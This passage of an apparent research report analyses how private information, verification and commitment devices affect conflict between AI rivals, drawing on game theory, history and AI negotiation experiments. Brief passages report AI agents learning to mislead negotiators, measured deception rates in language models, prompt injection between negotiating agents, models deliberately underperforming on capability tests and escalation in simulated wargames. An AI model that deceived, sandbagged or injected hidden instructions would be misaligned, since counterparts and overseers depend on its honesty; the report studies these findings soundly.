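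A could offer to share the savings by promising 0.65 to any B that proves it is strong. Both sides would then do better than in a war. But once B has proved its strength, A's best offer is 0.6 again, and nothing forces A to keep its promise.

Ali and colleagues study the general case, in which one side can disclose evidence and the other then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a buyer proves how much she values a product, for example, the seller will charge her that full amount. Ali and colleagues find equilibria ranging from full disclosure to complete silence. In some, the informed side gains by revealing part of what it knows.

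Partial proof can also prevent war. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Without proof, A's best offer is 0.4, and B fights whenever its chance is above 0.5, which is half the time. Now suppose B can prove that its chance is at least 0.5 without showing how much higher it is, and that every B in the upper half does so. A's best offer to such a B is 0.6, which they all accept. If B offers no proof, it must be in the lower half, so A offers 0.4 and B accepts. There is no war, and nearly every B in the upper half gets more than it would by fighting or by proving its exact strength.

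This works only if A interprets the proof generously. Scepticism from buyers leads Grossman's sellers to disclose the truth, but it can remove a strong rival's reason to prove anything. If A treated the proof as Grossman's buyers treat "at least six", it would conclude that B's chance was exactly 0.5 and offer 0.4. B would then gain nothing by giving the proof, and the two sides could go on fighting half the time.

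### Inspectors who see too much

Proving strength can also reveal something that a side needs to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model. One country makes a single offer of territory to another, whose army may be weak or strong. The second country can prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places.

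Let A be the country that makes the offer and B the country with the secrets. The numbers are the same as in the one-offer example. A can also launch a surprise attack on one of the two places, whether or not there is a war. If it picks the weak point, it gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15. If it picks the other place, it loses 0.1. A would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so without inspectors it doesn't launch the surprise attack.

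If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers 0.6, B accepts, and A then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 0.45. B expects 0.6 if it keeps the inspectors out and fights, so it refuses inspection. A weak B has no reason to let the inspectors in either, so A learns nothing from a refusal and makes the low offer as before. War follows whenever B is strong, even though B could have proved its strength.

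The argument depends on B being unable to prove its strength without also revealing its weak point. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if B could prove its strength alone, a strong B would do so and war would not happen. They write that a strong B would prefer this, but if A makes a single offer, a strong B would be exactly indifferent, because A still keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

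An AI system might find it hard to prove its strength without also revealing its weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the case where proof means handing over source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts. A rival that studied such a network to see how good it was at attacking could also learn how to attack it.

### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side chooses a commitment device that fixes what it will do and reveal, depending on the device its rival has chosen. B's device lets the inspectors in only if A's device binds A to offer an agreed share and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and punishes A, in this example by refusing every offer and fighting.

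In the 2022 version, B's agreed share equals its true chance of winning, so a strong B gets 0.7 and a weak B gets 0.4. In either case, A and B each get 0.1 more than they would expect from war.

The paper's main theorem covers any strategic situation with private information, not only war. According to the theorem, some set of devices produces a given outcome in equilibrium if the players could produce that outcome together and it gives every type of each player, on average, at least as much as that type could secure against opponents trying to punish it. This includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted, so a peaceful equilibrium always exists if the rivals have such devices.

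The proof is short. If all the players use the agreed devices, the devices reveal everyone's type and carry out the deal. If one player chooses a different device, the others punish it, and it can then get no more than it could secure for itself, which is no better than the deal. The punishment may fail if the cheat knows the others' types, so the devices must not reveal anything to a cheat. The devices that Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012 revealed their owners' types unconditionally. This left the punishing players open to exploitation, and those devices could support fewer outcomes.

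The deal in the example is not incentive compatible. A weak B would rather get 0.7 than 0.4, so if B only had to report its type, it would always claim to be strong. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make binding conditional commitments but cannot prove their types, but it requires the outcome to be incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because a weak B cannot falsely report that it is strong. It can either let its device reveal the truth and get 0.4, or withhold the truth, fight, and expect 0.3.

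Conditional disclosure would also make peace possible when both rivals hide their strength. In the earlier example, where each rival is equally likely to be weak or strong and war costs each side 0.1, no procedure could guarantee peace. With the devices, the rivals can divide the prize according to their true odds of winning. Two strong rivals then learn that they are equal, so each expects only 0.4 from war and accepts half. Before it knows its opponent's type, a strong rival expects 0.7 from this arrangement and a weak one expects 0.3, in each case 0.1 more than from war.

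### Programs that check each other

The devices in the theorem are abstract, and building them raises a problem of circularity. If A's device reveals its type only after B's has, and B's waits for A's, neither reveals anything. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz found a simple way around this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem recognise each other by identity in a similar way, so they would punish a rival whose program behaved identically but was written differently.

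To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend a program by Caspar Oesterheld that responds to how its opponent behaves. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated copies happens to cooperate unconditionally. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every copy up to the original.

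DiGiovanni and Clifton's version makes two decisions:

- To choose an action, it checks whether the rival's program would disclose its type and would keep its side of the deal. If so, it keeps its own side, and otherwise it punishes.
- To choose whether to disclose, it checks whether the rival's program would disclose in return and would also act as the agreement requires.

Occasionally, a shared random signal makes all the programs at one level of simulation disclose or cooperate without checking. The signal does not show how deep the simulation has gone, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

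A cheat can gain a little from the random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if the signal comes up with probability ε and the most anyone can win is 1, a cheat gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1, which is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01. But the simulations are only sure to stop when the signal comes up at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at this setting. Raising ε to 0.1 cuts the average to about 110 levels but raises the limit on a cheat's gain to about 0.23. The number of simulations grows exponentially with depth, so the programs would have to reuse earlier results to be practical. The program also occasionally punishes a rival that would have cooperated.

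### The sealed box

An AI system that lets a rival read its program can reveal the secrets the program is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that a system could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules and show only the strategy. This wouldn't help a system whose network has no such separation.

Another proposal is a sealed box. A and B each put a copy of themselves inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on anything outside. The copies work out what the two devices would do and report only the resulting actions and whatever the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This requires no mediator, because the copies make all the decisions and the box only keeps them from leaking information.

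In the inspectors example, A's copy would learn both B's strength and the location of the weak point. Only the share that B should get has to leave the box. A would then not need to promise to leave the weak point alone, because the A outside the box still would not know where it was.

The box has to run on somebody's hardware, and if that hardware belongs to A, B must trust A not to look inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that cryptography might replace the box. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without revealing those secrets to one another. In the standard example, two millionaires find out which is richer without either revealing their wealth. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could let B show that a particular network had passed a particular test without revealing the network.

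These methods can guarantee that a calculation is correct, but they can't stop a millionaire from entering a false figure. The rivals would still need a way to confirm that B had entered its true strength.

### Confirming a true copy

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that each side has to show that the code it has shared is the code that governs its behaviour. Otherwise, B could send a doctored copy into the box, and the copy could keep every promise while the original prepared to break them.

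A doctored copy is less of a problem when B only wants to prove its strength, because B can't easily fake a skill it doesn't have. If the copy can break through A's defences in a test that A's copy has chosen, B has software that can do this, whether or not B normally runs it. B could still exaggerate its strength by renting processors for the test, or hide it by sending in a poor copy.

A promise is much easier to fake, because it concerns everything B might do later. B could let A inspect the machines it runs on, but B might have other copies elsewhere, some of them switched off until a war began. Some computer chips can sign a statement of which program they are running, but each signature covers only one machine, and A would have to trust whoever made the chip. Direct access to B's machines might also help A attack them.

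Conditional disclosure relies on both proof and promises. B reveals its weak point only to an A that is bound not to use it, so if A can fake the binding, A could exploit the weak point and B should keep the inspectors out. The sealed box reduces the problem by keeping the weak point from A, but A must still be bound to give B the agreed share. Otherwise, once A knew that B was strong, it could offer B only 0.6.

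DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that rivals' designs may be incompatible. An AI system's commitments may be implicit in the parameters of its neural network, and a separately trained system might not be able to read them. Their developers might have to agree on a common design in advance, which competing companies or governments may be reluctant to do. A program that judges its rival by simulating it requires less agreement than one that looks for an exact match, but it still has to be able to run the rival's program.

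Some private information may also be very hard to verify. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). It raises the possibility that a complex system's willingness to fight cannot be summarised, so a rival could discover it only by simulating what the system would do in many situations.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their theorem assumes, and called their framework an idealised standard. They also left open how to build their program with machine learning, though they thought learned strategies could replace its fixed rules. Whether AI systems would develop such tools before they could fight a destructive war is a separate question.

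### Agreeing on which deal to enforce

Even perfect devices would not ensure peace, because the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. In the inspectors example there are many, and they divide what peace saves in different ways. When A thinks that B is equally likely to be weak or strong, three of them are:

| How the rivals share what peace saves | A strong B gets | A weak B gets | A gets on average |
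|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps all of it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| They share it equally | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| B keeps all of it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A already expects 0.45 from making its single low offer and risking war, so it gains nothing from the equal division. If A thought B was probably weak, it would prefer to risk the low offer. It might still accept the equal division if B's device was certain to refuse anything else, but A would have to know this before choosing its own device.

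In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the two sides choose their devices at the same time. Suppose each can choose a firm device, which demands 0.15 of the 0.2 that peace saves, or a flexible one, which asks for half but accepts 0.05 from a firm rival. Two flexible devices give each side 0.1, and two firm ones lead to war. A side expects to do better with a firm device if it thinks its rival is more likely to choose a flexible one. If both think so, both choose firm devices and fight, although each could have proved everything it knew to the other.

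Clifton calls this problem miscoordination and treats it as a cause of conflict that better disclosure does not remove. The post suggests that agents could commit in advance to a series of fallback bargaining procedures to use if their first demands clash. This might help, but the agents would have to agree on the fallbacks, and each would prefer ones that favoured itself.

Clifton also argues that agents with conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium available, so any failure to disclose conditionally must mean that doing so was not feasible. The example with firm devices suggests another possibility, that both rivals could disclose but neither does because neither has bound itself to terms the other will accept.

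Clifton warns that if commitments became somewhat more credible, but not perfectly credible, some agents might make threats more often, and total losses from conflict could rise.

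## Evidence from states, laboratory bargaining and AI negotiators

Nobody has observed a war between AI systems, so all the evidence on whether private information would lead them to fight is indirect. Some of it comes from wars between states, but researchers can rarely tell what each side knew before the fighting. Laboratory experiments solve that problem, because the researcher decides what each player knows, but the players stand to lose only a few dollars. AI agents that negotiate with each other or with people are the most similar to the AI systems this report considers, but experiments on them have mostly hidden preferences, costs or budgets rather than the chance of winning a fight.

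### Why researchers cannot easily see private information

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that if private information causes wars, nobody can predict whether a particular dispute between states will end in war, because a researcher who could do so would have to know more than the governments involved. The error term is the part of a statistical model that contains the variation the measured variables don't explain.

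In the one-offer example, suppose that a researcher studies 100 disputes in which A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A makes the low offer every time, and war follows in the 50 or so disputes where B is strong. If the researcher can see only what A sees, all 100 disputes look the same until B responds. If A had been able to see what set the 50 apart, it would have made a better offer in those disputes and avoided war.

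Governments' public statements are of little help, since governments have the same incentive to mislead the sources historians use as to mislead each other. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that should increase uncertainty, secrets that later became public, and records of what leaders said in private.

### Uncertainty and the balance of power

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) concludes from a one-offer model and data on past conflicts that uncertainty is greatest when two states are close to equal in power, which makes conflict between them more likely.

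Uncertainty about an opponent's strength can matter less when one side is far stronger. Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total strength. A has a strength of 100, and B's is equally likely to be 90 or 110. A's chance of winning is then about 0.53 or 0.48, a gap of 0.05. If A's strength were 900 instead, its chance would be 0.91 or 0.89, a gap of less than 0.02. If each side would lose 0.01 of what is at stake by fighting, A should risk a low offer that only the weaker B would accept in the first case, and make an offer that either B would accept in the second.

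Reed's finding fits the theory, but he infers uncertainty from the balance of power and does not observe what either government believed. Near-equal states might also fight more often for other reasons. A very weak state may give in without fighting, and two states may be nearly equal because one is overtaking the other, which creates a commitment problem.

Uncertainty about who would win can also make states more cautious. There is statistical evidence that conflict is less common when the outcome of a war would be harder to predict. This is consistent with the theory that private information causes war, because uncertainty that both sides share is not private information, and it makes war less attractive to rivals that dislike risk.

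### Secret alliances and published estimates

A better test would use something that only one side knew at the time but that researchers have since discovered. Secret alliances meet this condition because a state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent believes, and many of the treaties later became public. *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub, 2016) uses secret alliances to identify pairs of states that had reason to be too optimistic about their chances against each other, and finds that these pairs were more likely to come into conflict.

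The link between secret alliances and war is some of the most direct evidence from states, because it involves a real difference in what the two sides knew. But a state that already expects a war has more reason to look for an ally, and more reason to keep the ally secret if it plans to attack. The expectation of war may therefore explain some of the link.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, ask where uncertainty about military power comes from. They build new measures of this uncertainty from publicly available estimates of countries' military capabilities. They theorize that it depends on the state being assessed and its strategic surroundings, so researchers should not infer it from the balance of power alone.

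Published estimates at least measure how hard a country is to assess from outside, but they can't show what its rivals' intelligence services had found out or how much the country knew about itself.

### What American leaders said in private

Schub's *Are You Certain?* also examines how sure leaders were about their opponents, using more than 850 texts by individual speakers from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises involving the United States. He argues that certainty about an opponent's military makes peace more likely only when the available information justifies it. Leaders and advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, and this unjustified certainty can make war more likely. His results support this view.

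He expects the error to be most common when the officials in charge of diplomacy are excluded from making the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. In the one-offer example, suppose the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that B is strong. A side that reads the evidence correctly makes the safe offer and avoids war. A side that misreads it and is almost sure B is weak is more certain than the first side, but it makes the low offer and ends up at war 70 per cent of the time.

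Schub's documents record what officials told each other, which is much better evidence of their beliefs than public speeches. But they cover only one country, and only disputes that had already become crises. They also suggest that the danger came partly from the opponent's hidden strength, as in Fearon's account, and partly from mistakes in judging the evidence, which Fearon deliberately leaves out.

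### When states did prove their strength

Wars that good information prevented are harder to find in the historical record than wars that happened. Lindsey gives several examples of such prevention, in which soldiers or leaders proved their strength with little sacrifice. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet officers captured from the French relief force so he could confirm its defeat. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia then accepted his terms.

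In both cases, the proof was hard to fake and did not weaken the side that gave it. The French commander could trust his own officers, and knowing about their defeat did not help him reverse it. Austria was just as useful an ally after the Russians had read the treaty. The Japanese army, however, could not have explained its plans to Russia in 1904 without weakening itself. A few chosen cases can't show how often states can prove their strength without reducing it, but they do show that it is possible.

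### Evidence from how wars end

If fighting reveals strength, peace should last longer after a war in which the battles consistently favored one side. Werner and Yuen (2005) tested this in *Making and Keeping Peace*, a study of ceasefires between states. They found that ceasefires were more likely to last after such wars, and more likely to collapse when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop early.

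We would expect this if the rivals were learning from the battles. But peace could also last because a side that lost every battle is too damaged to start another war, whatever it has learned.

### Whether private information is needed at all

Jonathan Kirshner objected to the theory itself in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000). He argues that war is so complicated that rational people with the same information will often disagree about who would win. If so, private information isn't needed to explain why two governments were both confident of winning.

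Fearon had accepted that people disagree in this way but did not consider it fully rational, so the dispute is partly about the word "rational". It is also about a question of fact: whether two governments would still have disagreed after sharing everything they knew. Historical records can seldom answer this, because governments on the edge of war do not usually share everything they know. In a laboratory, experimenters can at least give two people the same information, or withhold some from one of them, and see whether it makes a difference.

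### Bargaining in the laboratory

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) was designed to separate the effects of private information and commitment problems, because it is hard to tell from observational data which one caused a war. The commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting between the players, private information made no significant difference.

This result challenges the view that private information is the main cause of war, but it has limits. The comparison comes from a setting where power was already shifting, which gave players a reason to fight even when nothing was hidden, so adding private information might have made little further difference. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect. The theory also does not predict that private information always leads to conflict.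 In the one-offer model, A risks war only if the gap between the possible types is large compared with the cost of war.

Earlier experiments on strikes come closer to the gamble in that model. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money that could be large or small. Only one person in each pair knew which. If they failed to agree, they lost the money, as a company and its workers lose income during a strike.

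Suppose two players are dividing a sum that is equally likely to be $6 or $2, and only one of them knows which. The uninformed player can expect to get $1 by always asking for it. Asking for $3 succeeds only when the sum is $6, but it earns $1.50 on average, so it is the better choice even though it risks a strike. If the possible sums were $6 and $4, the uninformed player would do better by asking for $2 every time and would have no reason to risk a strike. Forsythe and colleagues found more strikes in the games where the theory predicted them, and strikes were more common when the sum was small.

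The informed player with a small sum is like a strong B, because words alone cannot show that it is telling the truth. The experiment supports this part of the theory, although the players hid the size of the sum rather than how well they would fight.

People can also do better than the theory predicts. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) studied buyers and sellers who each knew only what an item was worth to themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile trade in this setting. Pairs who could talk before bidding completed more of the worthwhile trades than pairs who could not, and more than the theorem allows if both sides care only about money and mislead whenever they can.

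The theorem still holds, but many people seem to be more honest than it assumes, or at least better at agreeing on a price. People also depart from the theory in a way that causes conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players commonly refuse offers of less than a fifth of the sum, even though nothing is hidden and any money is better than none.

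These habits make it hard to apply laboratory results to AI systems. An AI system might have no reluctance to lie, which would make hidden strength more of a problem than it was in the laboratory. It might also not resent low offers, which would remove some conflicts that had nothing to do with hidden strength. Small stakes are probably a lesser worry, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size, and an experiment can reproduce the relative sizes in dollars.

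### An early AI negotiator

In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained some of the first AI agents to negotiate in ordinary language. For their paper *Deal or No Deal?*, they collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided a small set of books, hats and balls. Each person knew how many points each item was worth to them, but not to their partner. If they didn't agree, both scored nothing.

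The researchers first trained an agent to imitate the people in these conversations. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, by having it negotiate with a fixed copy of the imitating agent and rewarding it for its score. They also built a version that planned ahead by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. Against people, the agents did as follows:

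| Agent | Talks that ended in agreement | Agent's score when they agreed | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning got slightly better deals than the agent trained to imitate people, but it reached fewer of them and scored lower overall. Adding planning raised its average score on completed deals from 6.4 to 8.0, but this still did not make up for the talks that failed. The people negotiating against the agents lost more, with their average score falling from 5.8 to 4.2 as the agents became tougher.

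The tougher agents had no such problem against the imitating agent. The version with both reinforcement learning and planning reached agreement with it 94.4 per cent of the time. The tougher agent had learned how hard to push from an opponent that usually gave in, but people were more willing to walk away, so in the theory's terms it had misjudged their resolve. A system that practised mainly against copies of itself could make a similar mistake about a rival from another developer.

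Some of the agents also learned to mislead. They showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as if it were a concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this, but they were rewarded for points, and feigning interest earned points. The trick works only if the other side can't see the agent's values, just as a weak B can gain by claiming to be strong only if the other side can't see its strength.

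### Bargaining between language models

Language models can negotiate without any special training. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built bargaining games for them, including exchanges of resources and sales of goods. Pretending to be desperate raised a model's payoff by about 20 per cent against the standard version of GPT-4.

A claim to be desperate is cheap talk, which a listener in Fearon's model would ignore. The claim worked anyway, which suggests that the listening model was not reasoning as the theory assumes. Its trust may have prevented some failed deals, since a trusting negotiator is easy to reach agreement with, but such trust lasts only until the negotiator learns from being exploited.

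Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested how often eight models were deceptive in conversations that included a negotiation. They measured deception by how far the speaker's statements moved the listener's beliefs away from the truth. The models were deceptive in about 26 per cent of their turns, even when given harmless-looking goals. Models trained on human feedback, a standard way of making them helpful and safe, were still deceptive in 43 per cent of turns on average.

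These figures cover several kinds of conversation, not just bargaining, so they do not measure how often models bluff about strength. In the same study, further reinforcement learning with a reward for not misleading the listener reduced deception by 77.6 per cent compared with other models trained to follow instructions. Developers can therefore change how much a model misleads. That would help A and B only if each could tell how the other had been trained, since a developer that wanted an advantage could train its system to mislead.

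AI negotiators can make false statements by mistake as well as to bluff. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents built on language models are prone to inventing answers, losing track of long tasks and misstating their confidence. An agent that will sell for $40 but claims it needs $50 may be bluffing, or it may have lost track of its own limit. One way to tell is to look at many conversations, because mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, while bluffs should nearly always favour the speaker.

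If B's claims about its strength are partly bluff and partly error, A has even less reason to believe them, and B may find it harder to make a true claim convincing. An agent might also miscalculate its own reservation value and so refuse a deal that was better for it than war, a danger that the theory leaves out.

### Better deals and more deals

A model that negotiates better might reach more agreements, or it might only get a larger share of the gains from those it reaches. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate consumer purchases on behalf of buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different results, and some made costly mistakes, such as going over budget or accepting unreasonable deals.

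This is evidence that a stronger negotiator can do better at a weaker one's expense, but shifting the price in one side's favour creates no new value. For two AI rivals trying to avoid war, the share of possible deals they miss matters more than how they split the ones they reach. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the models tested had the most difficulty with games that had room for cooperation, and that even the most powerful models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

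*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Participants from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures of success, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some participants also used methods with no close human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which a message contains hidden instructions for the other agent.

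The agents' instructions strongly affected the results, so findings from a single set of instructions may reflect the wording more than the model. Reid and colleagues similarly note that language models can be sensitive to small changes in how a request is phrased. They also distinguish an agent's ability to succeed under given conditions from its reliability over repeated trials. A rival that reaches a good deal in 99 of 100 negotiations could still start a ruinous war in the remaining one.

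Most of these results come from models one or more generations old, so they cannot show how current models would bargain. The settings also differ from the one A and B face. A buyer who walks away from a sale usually loses only the chance to buy, and a company can often take a dispute to court. Reid and colleagues distinguish such settings from open environments, where agents from different organisations meet on public infrastructure with no central authority over them. Open environments are closer to the situation of A and B, though the agents in them usually cannot destroy each other.

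AI models can also hide what they are able to do, since some have deliberately underperformed on tests of their capabilities.

### An experiment closer to the theory

Researchers could test the theory on AI agents more directly by hiding one agent's chance of winning a fight from the other. Using the numbers from the one-offer example, they could privately tell the first agent whether it is weak or strong, with each equally likely, and let the second make a single offer. If the first agent refuses, a random draw decides who gets the prize, and both lose 0.1.

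Agents that bargain as the theory assumes would fight half the time. If the researchers raised the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 for each side, the agents should never fight, because the safe offer becomes the better choice. Agents that kept fighting at the higher cost would be bargaining badly, and hidden strength would not explain their fights. If the agents stopped fighting once both knew the odds, private information would be the likely cause of the earlier fights.

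The researchers could also let the informed agent send a message before the offer. In theory, the message should make no difference. If it reduced the number of fights, the agents would be more honest or more trusting than the theory assumes, as people often are in the laboratory. Repeating the test would show whether that honesty and trust persist in newer models and in agents that have played many rounds against each other.

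## Whether superhuman reasoning removes or sharpens the problem

Many of the AI negotiators in these experiments made mistakes that a better reasoner would avoid. Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether systems that reason far better than any human would stop fighting altogether.

### The case that good reasoners would never fight

The argument that superhuman reasoning removes the problem starts from the fact that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If A and B agreed on each side's chance of winning, they could divide the prize in that proportion and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. If they fight anyway, they must disagree about the odds, so at least one of them has a false belief that harms it. According to this argument, sufficiently rational systems would not hold such beliefs, and so would not fight.

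Agreeing on the odds is not enough to prevent war, because of the commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.9. Instead of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die and give A the whole prize on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, and B would end up with nothing 99 per cent of the time overall. Powell adds that private information often explains long wars poorly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states racing to build superintelligence, and also puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information.

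The claim about false beliefs is also weaker than it looks. In the one-offer example, A thinks there is an even chance that B is strong, and half of such rivals are. If this particular B is strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.45 when the true figure is 0.3. But A has not made a mistake, and thinking longer about the same evidence would not change its estimate that B is as likely to be strong as not. A lacks a fact that B has a reason to withhold. Aumann's theorem does not help, because it applies only if each side really knows the other's estimate.

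A rational agent, in Fearon's sense, does the best it can for itself given what it knows. Fey and Ramsay proved that when such agents hide their strength and war would do them little enough harm, no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace. Superhuman reasoning therefore removes the problem only if rivals can also prove facts about themselves and bind themselves to a deal. Some who think reasoning alone is enough reply that agents who leave themselves worse off than they could have been were not rational, but this makes their conclusion true by definition.

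Rivals with both abilities could settle even a disagreement that no evidence resolves. Suppose that A and B each put their own chance of winning at 75 per cent because their training gave them different starting beliefs. If war damage takes 0.1 from each side, both expect 0.65 from fighting, so no split satisfies both. But both would accept a simulated war with a binding result, because it destroys nothing and each expects 0.75 from it. Each would have to enter its real weapons, so the simulation would have to run somewhere neither side could look, such as the sealed box.

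### Merging two systems' goals

A more ambitious proposal is for the two rivals to merge. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares AI systems that want to cooperate with companies that want to do the same. Companies can trade, but then they have to pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because of private information. Or they can merge, which makes it harder to keep managers acting in the owners' interest. AI systems could build a third system whose goal is a weighted average of their own, then hand it all their information and assets. Each would only have to check the new system while they built it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

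Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might end up as a single system in this way. Minds that could not merge might instead modify themselves to share a goal, and a trusted third party would check that they had done so. That process could stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party to do the checking. A and B would lack a third party from the start.

Merging would handle the commitment problem well, because neither rival would have the means to attack after the handover. Hidden strength is harder to handle, because the rivals must first agree on how much weight each one's goals get. A weak B would ask for the weight that a strong B deserves, so fixing the weights in advance is the same as bargaining over shares.

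The rivals could instead leave the weights open and hand over everything, including their secrets, to the new system, which would work out who would have won a war and set the weights to match. In the one-offer example, a strong B would then get 0.7 and a weak B 0.4, as under conditional disclosure. This works only if neither side can hold anything back. A and B could transfer their processors in small batches, so that a cheat who stopped halfway would gain little, but B might still keep a copy of itself that A never knew about.

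A goal's weight can also differ from the share of resources it receives. Suppose each rival values each additional processor as much as the last, and the new system gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. A processor used for A's goal adds 0.6 to the total and one used for B's adds 0.4, so the new system uses all of them for A. If each rival's satisfaction instead grew with the square root of its share, A would get about 69 per cent. Two rivals that wanted a 60–40 split would have to account for this when choosing the weights, or write the split into the new system's goal.

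*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that AI systems could merge their goals. They may not have explicit utility functions (formulas that score every outcome), and without them merging would be no easier for AI systems than for humans. The post compares AI systems reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by studying each other's MRI scans. Both would need much better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

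One reply is that systems able to merge would gain an advantage over systems that could not, so competition would favour designs that allow merging. This is a reason to expect merging eventually, but not a reason to expect it before two systems have their first dangerous dispute.

### Fewer mistakes and better evidence

Better reasoning would reduce the disagreements that come from mistakes, and it could prevent war without removing all disagreement. Suppose the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.4, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. No deal is possible. If half of the excess over 1 comes from poor reasoning, better reasoning would bring the total down to 1.2, and a deal would become possible without either side revealing anything.

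The strongest argument that superhuman reasoning removes the problem is probably that it would reduce errors of judgement. Hammond and colleagues note that robust AI systems might avoid some of the errors that make human conflicts worse, because they could combine more information, consider more outcomes and estimate their own uncertainty accurately. How many wars this would prevent depends on how many wars come from mistakes, which historians and political scientists have not settled. Early evidence from language models was not reassuring. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations, and all five models they tested escalated, even when peaceful alternatives were available.

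A better reasoner could also infer more from whatever its rival leaves in view, such as its electricity use, its purchases of chips or the style of its past attacks. Suppose that A finds a clue about whether B is weak or strong, and that the clue is equally reliable for both types. In the one-offer example, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the probability that B is strong is below 0.6. The chance of war is then:

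| How often the clue is right | If A starts at 50% that B is strong | If A starts at 70% that B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 15% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

If A starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely, any of these clues makes war much less likely. If A starts out 70 per cent sure that B is strong, it makes the safe offer when it has no clue, so there is no war. A clue that is right 70 per cent of the time can lead A to think that B may be weak and make the low offer. In half of those cases B is strong, and war follows. A somewhat reliable clue can therefore cause wars that would not have happened without it, while a highly reliable one makes war very unlikely.

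### Better bluffing and better hiding

These figures assume that B does not tamper with the clue. A weak B would get 0.6 instead of 0.3 if it learned to look strong, so it has good reason to try, and better reasoning would help it succeed.

Hammond and colleagues describe a similar contest in financial markets, where traders can mislead others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that spoofers could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but that their spoofing became less effective as they did so. Bluffs about strength might also become less effective, because a bluff would have to look more like real strength to survive closer inspection, and that would be harder for a weak side to fake.

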